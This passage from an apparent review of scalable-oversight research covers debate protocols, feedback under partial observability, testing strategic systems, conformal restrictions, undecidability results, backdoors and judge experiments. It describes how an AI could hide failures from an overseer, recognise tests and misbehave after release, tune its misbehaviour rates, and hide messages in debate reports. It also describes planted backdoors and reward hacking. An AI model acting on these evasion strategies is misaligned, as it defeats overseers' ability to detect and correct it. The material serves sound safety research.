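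For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17. The weights can also be unequal. Suppose a regulator approves a drug if its manufacturing record is clean and at least two of three trials succeeded, and Alice says that the record is clean and all three trials succeeded. An error about the record would change the verdict by itself, so the record has a weight of 1. It would take errors about two trials to change the verdict, so each trial has a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5. Bob picks one statement to check in proportion to its weight, so he has a 40% chance of picking the record and a 20% chance of picking each trial. Whether Alice lied about the record or about two trials, he has a 40% chance of picking a false statement.

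If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, then in each round Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim she also got wrong. After d rounds, the person catches her in an error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table compares ρᵈ with qᵈ, the number of claims at the lowest level, for arguments with three levels and 99 sub-claims at every step.

| Alice's report at every step | ρ | ρ³ | q³ |
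|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is needed | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is needed | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and all are needed | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first case, a single debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64. If Alice has to win 191 debates in a row, a false claim survives less than 5% of the time. This requires up to 191 human judgements. Requiring so many wins does not reduce completeness, because an honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate.

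She also has to state only 297 sub-claims in each debate (99 at each of three levels) instead of 970,299. However, she must be able to answer the higher-level sub-claims without working through everything beneath them. The protocol therefore suits a system that has learned to judge such claims directly and can justify any part of its judgement on request.

### What the new protocol improves

Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over a range of questions, but the protocol of Li and colleagues is sound in the worst case. The chance of exposing Alice is therefore at least 1/ρᵈ for any false claim she makes, even one she chose because it is hard to refute.

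Its equilibrium is also stronger because it uses dominant strategies, which a player can't improve on whatever the other player does. If Alice has the correct answer and a stable argument, she wins by being honest, however Bob behaves. If her answer is wrong, enough repeated random checks will almost certainly catch her, whatever she tries. Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to Alice, so training doesn't have to keep adjusting him as she changes. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable.

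Bob also no longer needs to know what Alice knows. He only has to understand the structure of her argument well enough to calculate the weights. This is easy for a majority vote but may not be for a complicated rule, because the number of sets that could change the verdict can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims. Where the calculation is easy, an ordinary program could do Bob's part, so the overseer would not have to trust a second AI system.

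This brings the protocol close to the single-prover method of Chen and colleagues, in which the verifier checks random entries in a record of the whole computation. Both need arguments that tolerate errors, but Li and colleagues can target their checks. In the three-level example, Alice can support a false claim by misreporting as few as 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 lowest-level claims. Checking these claims at random finds a lie about once in 197 attempts. Bob looks only under the sub-claims that Alice says are true, so he finds a lie about once in 58 attempts.

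In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the single-prover method more efficient by using the overseer's control over the machine that runs the prover. The overseer can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Since the prover doesn't remember the first question, it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination of a saved copy used the same idea.

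The number of human judgements the verifier needs then no longer grows when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the guarantee doesn't rely on cryptography. In a test that replaced the human judge with a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier typically needed about 76 answers from the classifier, even for a computation that consulted it 67 million times. Checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation had more than about seven million such steps.

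The method fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind, which is a realistic concern for an agent with access to files or the internet. The prover also has to carry out the whole computation, and the verifier has to read a full description of it once in advance. For an argument too long for Alice to write out, the overseer still needs a protocol that expands one branch at a time.

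### A limit on every such protocol

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than ρᵈ if it treats human judgement as a black box, as the earlier proofs about debate do. Many different sets of the lowest-level claims would change the final verdict if reversed. A checker who asks few questions about these claims must leave at least one such set almost unexamined. Reversing the human answers in that set alone would change the correct verdict, but the checker would rarely ask a question that revealed the difference.

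They show that the checker's probability of accepting the claim can then change by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right at least 95% of the time in both situations, the checker needs m to be at least 0.9 × ρᵈ. If ρᵈ is 64, the checker needs at least 58 questions. The result applies to every problem whose divisions all have a sensitivity of at least ρ, not just to the hardest problems of a given size. Li and colleagues therefore call their protocol instance-optimal, although repeating it to make errors very rare adds a further factor.

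The bound counts both Bob's questions and the judge's. In practice, Bob would answer his own questions by predicting what a person would say, so people may have to make far fewer judgements. Doubly-efficient debate requires only one human judgement, but the debaters must work through all qᵈ claims.

The proof also assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Real judgements are related. Someone who rejects one study for having no control group will probably reject others for the same reason. A protocol that exploited such patterns could do better than the bound, just as Chen and colleagues need only one question when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Li and colleagues doubt that methods like Shamir's could ever apply to human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would help, and whether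 Bob could use the limits on Alice's computing power.

### Which questions have stable arguments

Stable arguments draw on many pieces of evidence, none of which is essential. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras expect to find them in empirical science and law. In their software example, Alice would have to provide enough tests that her code would still look reliable if Bob doubted any one of them.

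A proof is different, because every step has to be correct. If Alice splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, ρ is 2 at each level and ρᵈ is 1,024. A debate is then no better at finding one faulty step than picking a step at random. Barnes raised this objection in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, noting that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the protocol doesn't reduce the work of checking them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest that future protocols might have a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest, but this would not help with a delicate argument about how people would read a legal contract.

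An overseer can sometimes make an argument more stable by asking for several independent pieces of evidence for each sub-claim and taking a majority vote. This fails if the pieces of evidence share an error, such as the same faulty data, and the protocol can't detect shared errors. The overseer therefore needs the evidence to be independent for safety as well as usefulness, and has to establish that independence in some other way.

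Mathematicians can also add redundancy artificially, by re-encoding a problem so that any error affects a large part of the new version. Irving noted that this would make almost any argument formally stable. The theorem excludes such re-encoding by requiring that Alice know the answers to the sub-claims, which she generally would not once they were encoded.

Nobody has measured how many questions have stable arguments that a system could give. Barnes did not think the protocol should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, since it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had described. Overseers could already be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was recognising the honest ones. She thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence. But she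 also said a system that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations may work out what a sentence means and have no compact argument that would convince a person. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof.

An overseer who rejects delicate arguments can reject an honest answer when the question is close. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption, so the right answer is yes. If Alice reports this honestly, her argument has a ρ of 50 and she loses. If she exaggerates and reports 66, she passes the test for sensitivity, and checking one paper exposes her 24% of the time. If she gives the wrong answer and reports that 66 papers don't support the assumption, she is exposed 26%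 of the time. A single debate therefore favours either lie over the honest answer and hardly distinguishes between the two lies. Repeated debates would expose both lies, but the honest answer would still lose.

Neither protocol lets Alice answer that the question is too close to call. An overseer who uses debate to decide which answers to rely on can treat a lost debate as "undecided", and the only harm is a missing answer. But using the same result as a training signal penalises the system for reporting the evidence accurately.

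## Proofs about what observation and feedback cannot settle

Every debate protocol ends with a person judging something small, such as one paper or one clause of a contract. The proofs assume that the person can see everything relevant to that judgement. If part of what happened is hidden from them, their answers may lack information a developer needs, however many are collected. Theorists call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether the available feedback is enough to determine the quantity a developer wants to learn.

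### Feedback from an overseer who cannot see everything

In the standard model of human feedback, an overseer compares two episodes of a system's behaviour, worth G and G′, and prefers the first with probability

σ(β(G − G′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here β measures how reliably the overseer picks the better episode. If β is 1 and the first episode is worth 2 more than the second, the overseer prefers the first 88% of the time. A developer can calculate the difference in worth between any two episodes from such percentages. With enough comparisons, the developer can therefore work out the worth of every episode, apart from a constant added to all of them. That constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

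This only works if the overseer sees both episodes in full. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the overseer doesn't. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software while the overseer reads a log, and the assistant can run a command in a way that discards its error messages. When the log shows no errors, the overseer has to guess whether there were none or the assistant discarded them, and rewards the assistant according to what they believe happened.

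A simplified version has three outcomes, with invented values. A successful installation is worth G₁ = 10, a visible failure G₂ = 0, and a hidden failure G₃ = −10, because the owner will go on to rely on software that was never installed. When the log shows no error, the overseer gives success a probability of 0.9 and hidden failure 0.1. A clean log therefore scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and a log with an error scores 0.

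Suppose that half of all installations fail. An assistant that leaves errors visible averages a score of 4 and a true value of 5, while one that discards them averages a score of 8 and a true value of 0. Training on the scores therefore teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The overseer's belief may have been reasonable before training, but after it only half of the clean logs come from successes. An overseer who knew this would give clean logs a score of 0, their average true value. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaved would give correct feedback on average, but they consider this case unrealistic.

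Lang and colleagues call the assistant's trick deceptive inflation, because it improves the score by making the overseer overestimate the result. If an overseer is too sceptical and suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the work, the assistant may instead print pages of detail that nobody wants to read. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

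They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training on the scores selects behaviour that scores higher than the truly best behaviour but has lower true value. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees. An episode's score minus its true value equals the overseer's overestimate minus their underestimate. This difference is larger on average for the selected behaviour than for the best behaviour, so the selected behaviour must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

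### Correcting for what the overseer believes

A developer who knows the overseer's beliefs can try to correct for them. In the example, feedback determines only the difference between G₂ and the combination 0.9 × G₁ + 0.1 × G₃, so we can set G₂ to 0. If we raise G₁ by t and lower G₃ by 9t, where t can be positive or negative, the combination changes by 0.9t − 0.9t = 0.

| Change | Success, G₁ | Visible failure, G₂ | Hidden failure, G₃ | Score for a clean log |
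|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true values) | 10 | 0 | −10 | 8 |
| t = −2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| t = −3 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 8 |

The overseer would give the same feedback in all three rows, so the developer can't learn which row is true, even from unlimited feedback. If either of the lower two rows were true, the assistant should hide its failures, and in the last row a hidden failure is even better than a success.

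Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and state exactly when it disappears. Let B be the table of the overseer's beliefs about what lies behind each observation, and let Γ be the rule that adds up the rewards for individual moments into the worth of an episode. A known belief model settles the worth of every episode, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

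The left side is the set of changes in values that leave all the overseer's scores the same (ker B) and that could result from changing the rewards for individual moments (im Γ). The condition is that zero is the only such change.

A developer can meet the condition by giving the overseer more varied observations. Suppose some episodes end with a quick test of the software, and an unclear result lowers the overseer's belief in success to 0.5. Feedback then also determines 0.5 × G₁ + 0.5 × G₃, which is 0 in the example. Only G₁ = 10 and G₃ = −10 fit both scores.

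Another way is to assume more about the values. If only the final state of the computer matters, a hidden failure is worth the same as a visible one, and G₁ is the only unknown. But a developer who assumed this in the example would wrongly conclude that hiding errors does no harm.

Lang and colleagues tried correcting for beliefs in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the assistant kept hiding errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

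The developer's model of the overseer must also be accurate. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small the errors in the assumed beliefs must be depends on how much the observations differ. Suppose a developer thinks a clean log gives the overseer a belief of 0.85, when it actually gives 0.9. With the unclear test result as the second observation, the developer infers that G₁ is about 11.4 and G₃ about −11.4, which is harmless. If the second observation instead gave the overseer a belief of 0.89, the same mistake would lead the developer to infer G₁ = 7.25 and G₃ = 12.25, and hidden failures would look better than successes.

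People rarely hold beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling overseers' expectations about the features they care about, such as whether the software works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) analyses when a known model of the overseer's beliefs is enough to recover their values. The developer could also ask the system what happened, but this brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

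### Testing a system that acts strategically

A system may also behave well only because someone is testing it. Suppose that the principal releases a system only if it behaves well in N tests, and that the system gains only by misbehaving after release. If it cannot tell a test from real use, it has to misbehave with the same probability, m, each time. The probability that it passes every test and then misbehaves is

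(1 − m)ᴺ × m

This is highest when m = 1/(N + 1). The system therefore does best by misbehaving 10% of the time with nine tests and 1% of the time with 99. More tests make it misbehave less often but barely raise the chance of catching it, since it passes all nine tests 39% of the time and all 99 tests 37% of the time.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a more general model. The principal keeps the system uncertain by resetting its memory or running identical copies of it, so that it never knows how many tests it has already taken. Economists call this imperfect recall. Not being released is worth 0 to the system, misbehaving after release is worth R, and behaving well after release is worth L. If the principal releases only systems that pass every test, the system's best rate of good behaviour is

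N/(N + 1) × R/(R − L)

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. The simple model is the case where L is 0. In the main analysis L is −1, so the system would rather stay unreleased than do what the principal wants. Its rate of misconduct then falls towards 1/(R + 1) as the number of tests grows, and not towards zero. The table uses R = 9.

| Value to the system of behaving well after release, L | Misconduct with 9 tests | Chance of passing all 9 | Misconduct with 99 tests | Chance of passing all 99 |
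|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19% | 15% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 10% | 39% | 1% | 37% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A system that dislikes doing what the principal wants misbehaves often enough for the tests to expose it, while one that gains something from honest work behaves perfectly once there are enough tests. If the principal can tolerate some misconduct, a lower pass mark may be better. With R = 9 and L = −1, a principal who used a large number of tests and set the pass mark slightly below 90% would get good behaviour about 90% of the time, even from a misaligned system. A lower pass mark does not help if a single lapse could be catastrophic.

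The model covers only one task after release, and the result can reverse for a system in long use. Suppose a system performs a million tasks after 99 tests, its memory is reset before every test and task, and a single act of misconduct is enough to achieve its aim. It then does best to misbehave about once in 108,000 tasks. At that rate it passes all 99 tests 99.9% of the time and almost certainly achieves its aim later. The tests are informative only if there are enough of them relative to the system's opportunities to misbehave after release.

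All these results fail if the system can recognise a test, because a misaligned system then behaves well in every test and misbehaves after release. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen call such a test "worthless". Suppose the principal initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. If the system can't recognise tests, passing 99 of them reduces that chance to about 4% when L is 0, and to roughly one in 800,000 when L is −1 and R is 9. If it can recognise them, the chance stays at 10% however many it passes.

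Testing can still work when the clues are only partial. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that enough tests will expose the system if every clue it might observe has at least some fixed probability of appearing in the tests. The system must sometimes misbehave after at least one of these clues, because otherwise release would not be worthwhile for it. If that clue appears in one test in 1,000 and the system then misbehaves 10% of the time, the principal needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

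The proof does not cover clues that appear only in real use. For example, a system might wait until someone publishes the prime factors of RSA-2048, which no tester could include in a test. Making tests realistic on average is therefore not enough, because a single clue that testers can't reproduce may let the system tell real use from a test.

Randomness can partly replace the loss of memory. A principal could draw the number of tests at random from 0 to 99 without telling the system. A misaligned system with L = −1 then does best to misbehave on its first task, which comes after release only one time in 100. But the principal has to follow the draw, even when it is 0 and she must release the system untested. A principal who won't do this learns nothing useful from the tests, because the system can work out when she would release it.

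The analysis assumes that the overseer can perfectly judge whether the system behaved well in a test, so a failure the overseer missed would count as a pass. The overseer must therefore be able to judge the work as well as disguise the test. Only measurement can show whether released models can recognise tests.

### Adjusting the restrictions as the system runs

A principal who can't certify a system in advance can adjust the restrictions on it while it runs. Conformal methods offer statistical guarantees for this adjustment. The best-known form, conformal prediction, uses past cases to set a threshold that limits errors on the next case. It assumes past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to come in any order. A system that behaves differently after testing breaks this assumption.

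Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a form that makes no assumption about how future cases are distributed. An agent scores several possible actions, which always include a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. Overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score the same actions. The method then takes the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Δ(a)

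U(a) is the agent's own score. Δ(a) adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the baseline, and λ sets the level of caution. After each action, the principal records a loss between 0 and 1. λ then changes by η × (loss − α), where η is the step size and α is the target average loss, so a harmful action makes the method more cautious and a harmless one makes it slightly less cautious.

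We can derive the guarantee by adding up these changes. After T actions,

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(η × T)

If a high enough λ always stops the losses, λ can't keep rising, so the last term shrinks as T grows. If α is 5%, η is 0.1, and λ starts at 0 and never exceeds 10, the average loss is at most 15% after 1,000 actions and 6% after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. In Overman and Bayati's experiments with games and a deliberately misaligned coding agent, the actual violation rates were close to the targets.

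The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A rate of 6% allows 600 harmful actions in 10,000, and the most important action could be among them. If the harm is irreversible, a lower rate afterwards cannot make up for it.

The method also depends on three conditions. First, the principal must observe the losses, because a hidden failure counts as zero loss, which lowers λ and gives the agent more freedom. If half of all harmful actions go unnoticed, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. Second, at least one overseer must score a harmful action differently from the baseline. Otherwise Δ is zero and the method won't block the action at any level of caution. Third, the baseline must be safe. Doing nothing is safe for a program that edits code, but may not be for one flying an aircraft.

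### No checker works for every system

Other theorems appear to rule out certifying AI systems at all. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider agents in which a language model can run programs on a computer. They call an agent unsafe if it ever instructs the computer to run a program from a dangerous class. Any program that behaves the same way as one in the class is also in the class, so rewriting a dangerous program without changing its behaviour doesn't make it acceptable.

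The basic example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The harmless program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians believe no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, the search never finishes and the agent is safe. Determining whether the agent is safe would therefore settle a famous open problem. More generally, a checker that worked for every agent of this kind could determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

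Franco and Gershenson also show how to construct, for any proposed checker, an agent that the checker misjudges. The agent runs the checker on its own description, then requests a dangerous program if the checker predicts that the agent is safe, and a harmless one otherwise.

These proofs show that no algorithm gives the right answer about every agent, but any particular agent might still be possible to check. A checker can be sound by rejecting every agent it cannot prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones. Designers can also avoid releasing an agent whose safety depends on an unsolved problem about prime numbers. They can limit how long each program runs, allow only programs from a short list, and choose an agent whose safety can be proved.

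Franco and Gershenson accept that safety becomes decidable once an agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, but they prove that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This result again concerns the agents whose safety is hardest to decide. Because the problem is in PSPACE, Shamir's interactive proofs could in principle convince a verifier with limited computing power that an agent is safe, provided the agent has an exact mathematical description. It would be difficult to find a prover with enough computing power.

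They add that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For instance, one agent might write programs but be unable to run them, while another runs whatever programs it receives. Certifying each agent as safe would then be little evidence that the pair is safe, so designers would also have to restrict how agents interact.

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that if attackers can modify an agent in any way they like, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. The paper also proves that an algorithm can certify safety over a fixed number of steps in a practical amount of time, which Nayebi calls a "decidable island". The certificate doesn't cover later steps, so someone would have to renew it.

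### Backdoors and cases too rare to find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test of its answers will reveal. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change an input to get the answer they want. Testers can't reproduce the key, and without it the classifier appears normal, so good results on any number of test cases do not rule out a backdoor.

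The theorem concerns backdoors that a dishonest developer could plant, and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. A principal can respond by controlling how the system is made, for example by training it in-house or requiring a record detailed enough for others to repeat the training. These measures rely on evidence about how the system was made, which a buyer who receives only the finished model doesn't have.

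Nayebi has also studied how much communication alignment requires, in a paper that first appeared in 2025. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, which may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. The agents exchange messages until their expectations for each objective differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

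M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The minimum applies even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that aligning a system with all human values is intractable.

Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, but the number of messages it may need grows with D, the number of possible situations. If the situations are possible requests to a language model, D is far too large for this to be practical, since there are more than 10¹⁴¹ strings of 100 letters. Under further assumptions about how agents update their beliefs, the lower bound also grows with D.

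A large D also makes rare problems hard to find. Nayebi argues that when there are many possible situations and limited samples, the samples will miss some of the rare harmful ones, and that this makes reward hacking "globally inevitable". Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

Nayebi proposes that people reduce the problem by agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating their checks on the situations where errors would be most dangerous. But they may not know which situations those are if the system knows more than they do.

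The bound on communication also proves only that some objectives and starting beliefs are this hard to reconcile, not that the ones people actually have are among them. Many useful systems don't need to agree with everyone about everything. For example, a program that summarises patient records has to meet the hospital's requirements, and the principal can stop it from doing other work.

The reply that designers can choose checkable systems is therefore a good mathematical answer to these theorems. In practice, it applies best to the parts people write themselves, such as permissions, time limits and the list of tools. It applies less well to a trained network, because training selects for performance, not ease of proof. Developers who accepted only networks they could prove safe might have to give up much of the ability they wanted, and none of the theorems quantifies that loss.

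### Correct verdicts can still leave room for steering

A correct verdict in a debate doesn't determine what else the overseer comes to believe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge design is safe, and any three of her twenty correct arguments would be enough. She could pick the three that mention faults in a rival supplier's steel. The judge would correctly decide that the design is safe, but might also become less likely to buy from the rival, even though nobody debated which supplier to use.

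Holland and colleagues study this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports a probability at each step. Her reports only have to be close to the correct probabilities, and when the sensitivity K is 1, she can be wrong by nearly 1/600. She can use this margin to send one message by making all her reports slightly too high, or another by making them all slightly too low.

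Suppose the correct probability at every step is 0.5, and Alice reports either 0.501 or 0.499. The protocol uses her reports to generate a record of ones and zeros. No single entry reveals much, but after a million steps a reader who counted the ones could tell with about 98% accuracy which message she had sent. Her reports would stay within the permitted margin and have a negligible effect on the final verdict. Holland and colleagues show that the information the reader gains can grow in proportion to the number of steps, until the reader knows the whole message.

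Holland and colleagues measure how much information what the judge sees of the debate contains about something outside the question. The judge need not notice this information or change their mind. The result therefore proves that honest debates leave room for a hidden signal, but not that a debater can use framing to persuade a human judge. Holland and colleagues also mention a measure based on how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants, but they use the information measure to analyse debate.

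As a partial remedy, they also have Bob compare Alice's reports with the correct probabilities over many steps. Small errors in the same direction add up, while random errors tend to cancel out, so a persistent bias becomes visible even when each report is acceptable on its own. The check creates more work for the judge and limits only this kind of signal. Alice might still avoid detection by making some reports too high and others too low in a pattern that her intended reader knows. The check also would not affect the debate about the bridge, where all of her statements are accurate and the bias comes from which ones she chose.

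## Experiments with human and machine judges

The proofs about debate either assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly or leave others to measure the judge's error rate. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, but oversight matters most for questions that nobody can answer independently. Researchers therefore simulate this situation by giving the judge less information or ability than the system that advises it. They withhold the correct answers and count how often the judge finds them. Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the system sits between a judge who knows less and experts who know more.

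Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that someone deciding whether to accept a deployed model's answer is often in a similar position to the judge in consultancy, since only one model is arguing and nobody is challenging it.

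### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found a clear benefit from debates that could run as long as the judge wanted. Their questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, so general knowledge was little help. Two debaters read the story and defended different answers. The judge had not read it but could see short quotations marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

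The 19 participants were 12 members of New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. In some sessions, GPT-4 served as the debaters or the adviser, but the judge was always a person.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | One adviser | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | One adviser | 76 | 80% |

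Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge with the whole story would be right about 92.5% of the time. Judges of debates between people came within nine points of this while seeing only 3.5% of the story on average. Debate's ten-point advantage over a human adviser is less certain. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25, and the researchers added the adviser sessions only in the last months of the experiment, when the mix of participants had changed.

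More skilled arguers made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Consultancy can therefore look safe in an experiment if the AI system is bad at deception.

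Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in the judges' mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which should become harder as advisers become more capable. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence, which should happen less often as debaters become more capable, although dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest side missed better strategies.

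In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers recruited 30 human judges, kept the 21 who did best in a qualifying phase, and collected 953 judgements from them in the final test. They also used language models as judges.

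| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Their confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. If an overseer ignored every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions would remain, and the judges would have answered 94% of them correctly. Very high confidence was less reliable in the earlier experiment, where judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

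Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected arguments for persuasiveness. Stronger selection made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because the adviser's arguments for wrong answers improved more than its arguments for right ones. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already taught the models to argue well for right answers, leaving more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. This is direct evidence that selecting for a judge's approval can produce more misleading advice. But the researchers only selected among outputs, and training would change the model itself.

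These experiments show that an opponent can help a judge who lacks information, provided the judge can verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Apart from lacking the story, the judge in their experiment was as able as the debaters, and could have answered most of the questions by reading for half an hour. A system that has learned something from millions of examples may have no passage to quote. The stories are also short enough for an honest debater to search for contradictions, so the experiment hardly tests how debate copes with the obfuscated arguments that appeared in the 2020 physics debates.

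### Advisers who choose their own answer

If a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always accepts its advice will be right half the time. Working systems are right more often than that, so a judge has to be more accurate to improve on accepting their answers. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, judges were right 60% of the time with a dishonest human consultant and 74% of the time overall. If half the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with an honest one. If only one consultant in ten had been dishonest and judges had behaved in the same way, they would have been right 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85% of the time, about the same as in debate. Accepting every answer would have been right 90% of the time.

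Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy with language models as judges. When they assigned the adviser's answer at random, debate beat consultancy on every task. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had read, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was just less capable. The mixed results matter more for oversight, because a future overseer may be able to read everything a system has read and still not follow its reasoning.

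When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add in *Confirmation bias* that debate did not consistently improve overall accuracy under this arrangement. With debate, judges did better when the model's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right. Debate therefore made oversight sounder but less complete, which a principal might accept if a wrong answer would do more harm than a missing one.

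Later work trained models to debate instead of only selecting their best arguments. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in 2024 that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. Recchia and colleagues note that the strongest alternative to debate in that study was double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer. Part of debate's benefit may therefore come from the judge hearing both cases, even if the debaters never respond to each other.

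Judges in the story experiments had no prior reason to favour either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already had views about COVID-19. They judged factual claims about the disease after either an AI debate or advice from a single AI system (consultancy). Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% changed from a right answer to a wrong one after consultancy, compared with 8.6% after debate. Among those who had started with the right answer, the figures were about 36% and 13%. Consultancy also raised the confidence of people who remained wrong more than debate did. These results extend the case for debate to judges who already hold opinions, but the experiment used claims whose truth other people had already established.

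### Judges who know that the system is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the judges knew that a model was right most of the time. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Each question had two possible answers, and the model's initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. The participants answered alone, then questioned the model and answered again. Half also read arguments the model wrote for both answers.

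Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answers. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 errors but rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. The 72 corrections overstate their skill at catching errors, because in 20 of them the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies.

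If those rates held for a model that was right 99% of the time, then over a thousand questions judges would catch about four of its ten errors and reject roughly 180 correct answers. An overseer can therefore catch some errors and still make the combined verdict less accurate. Reading both arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy. It did help participants when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

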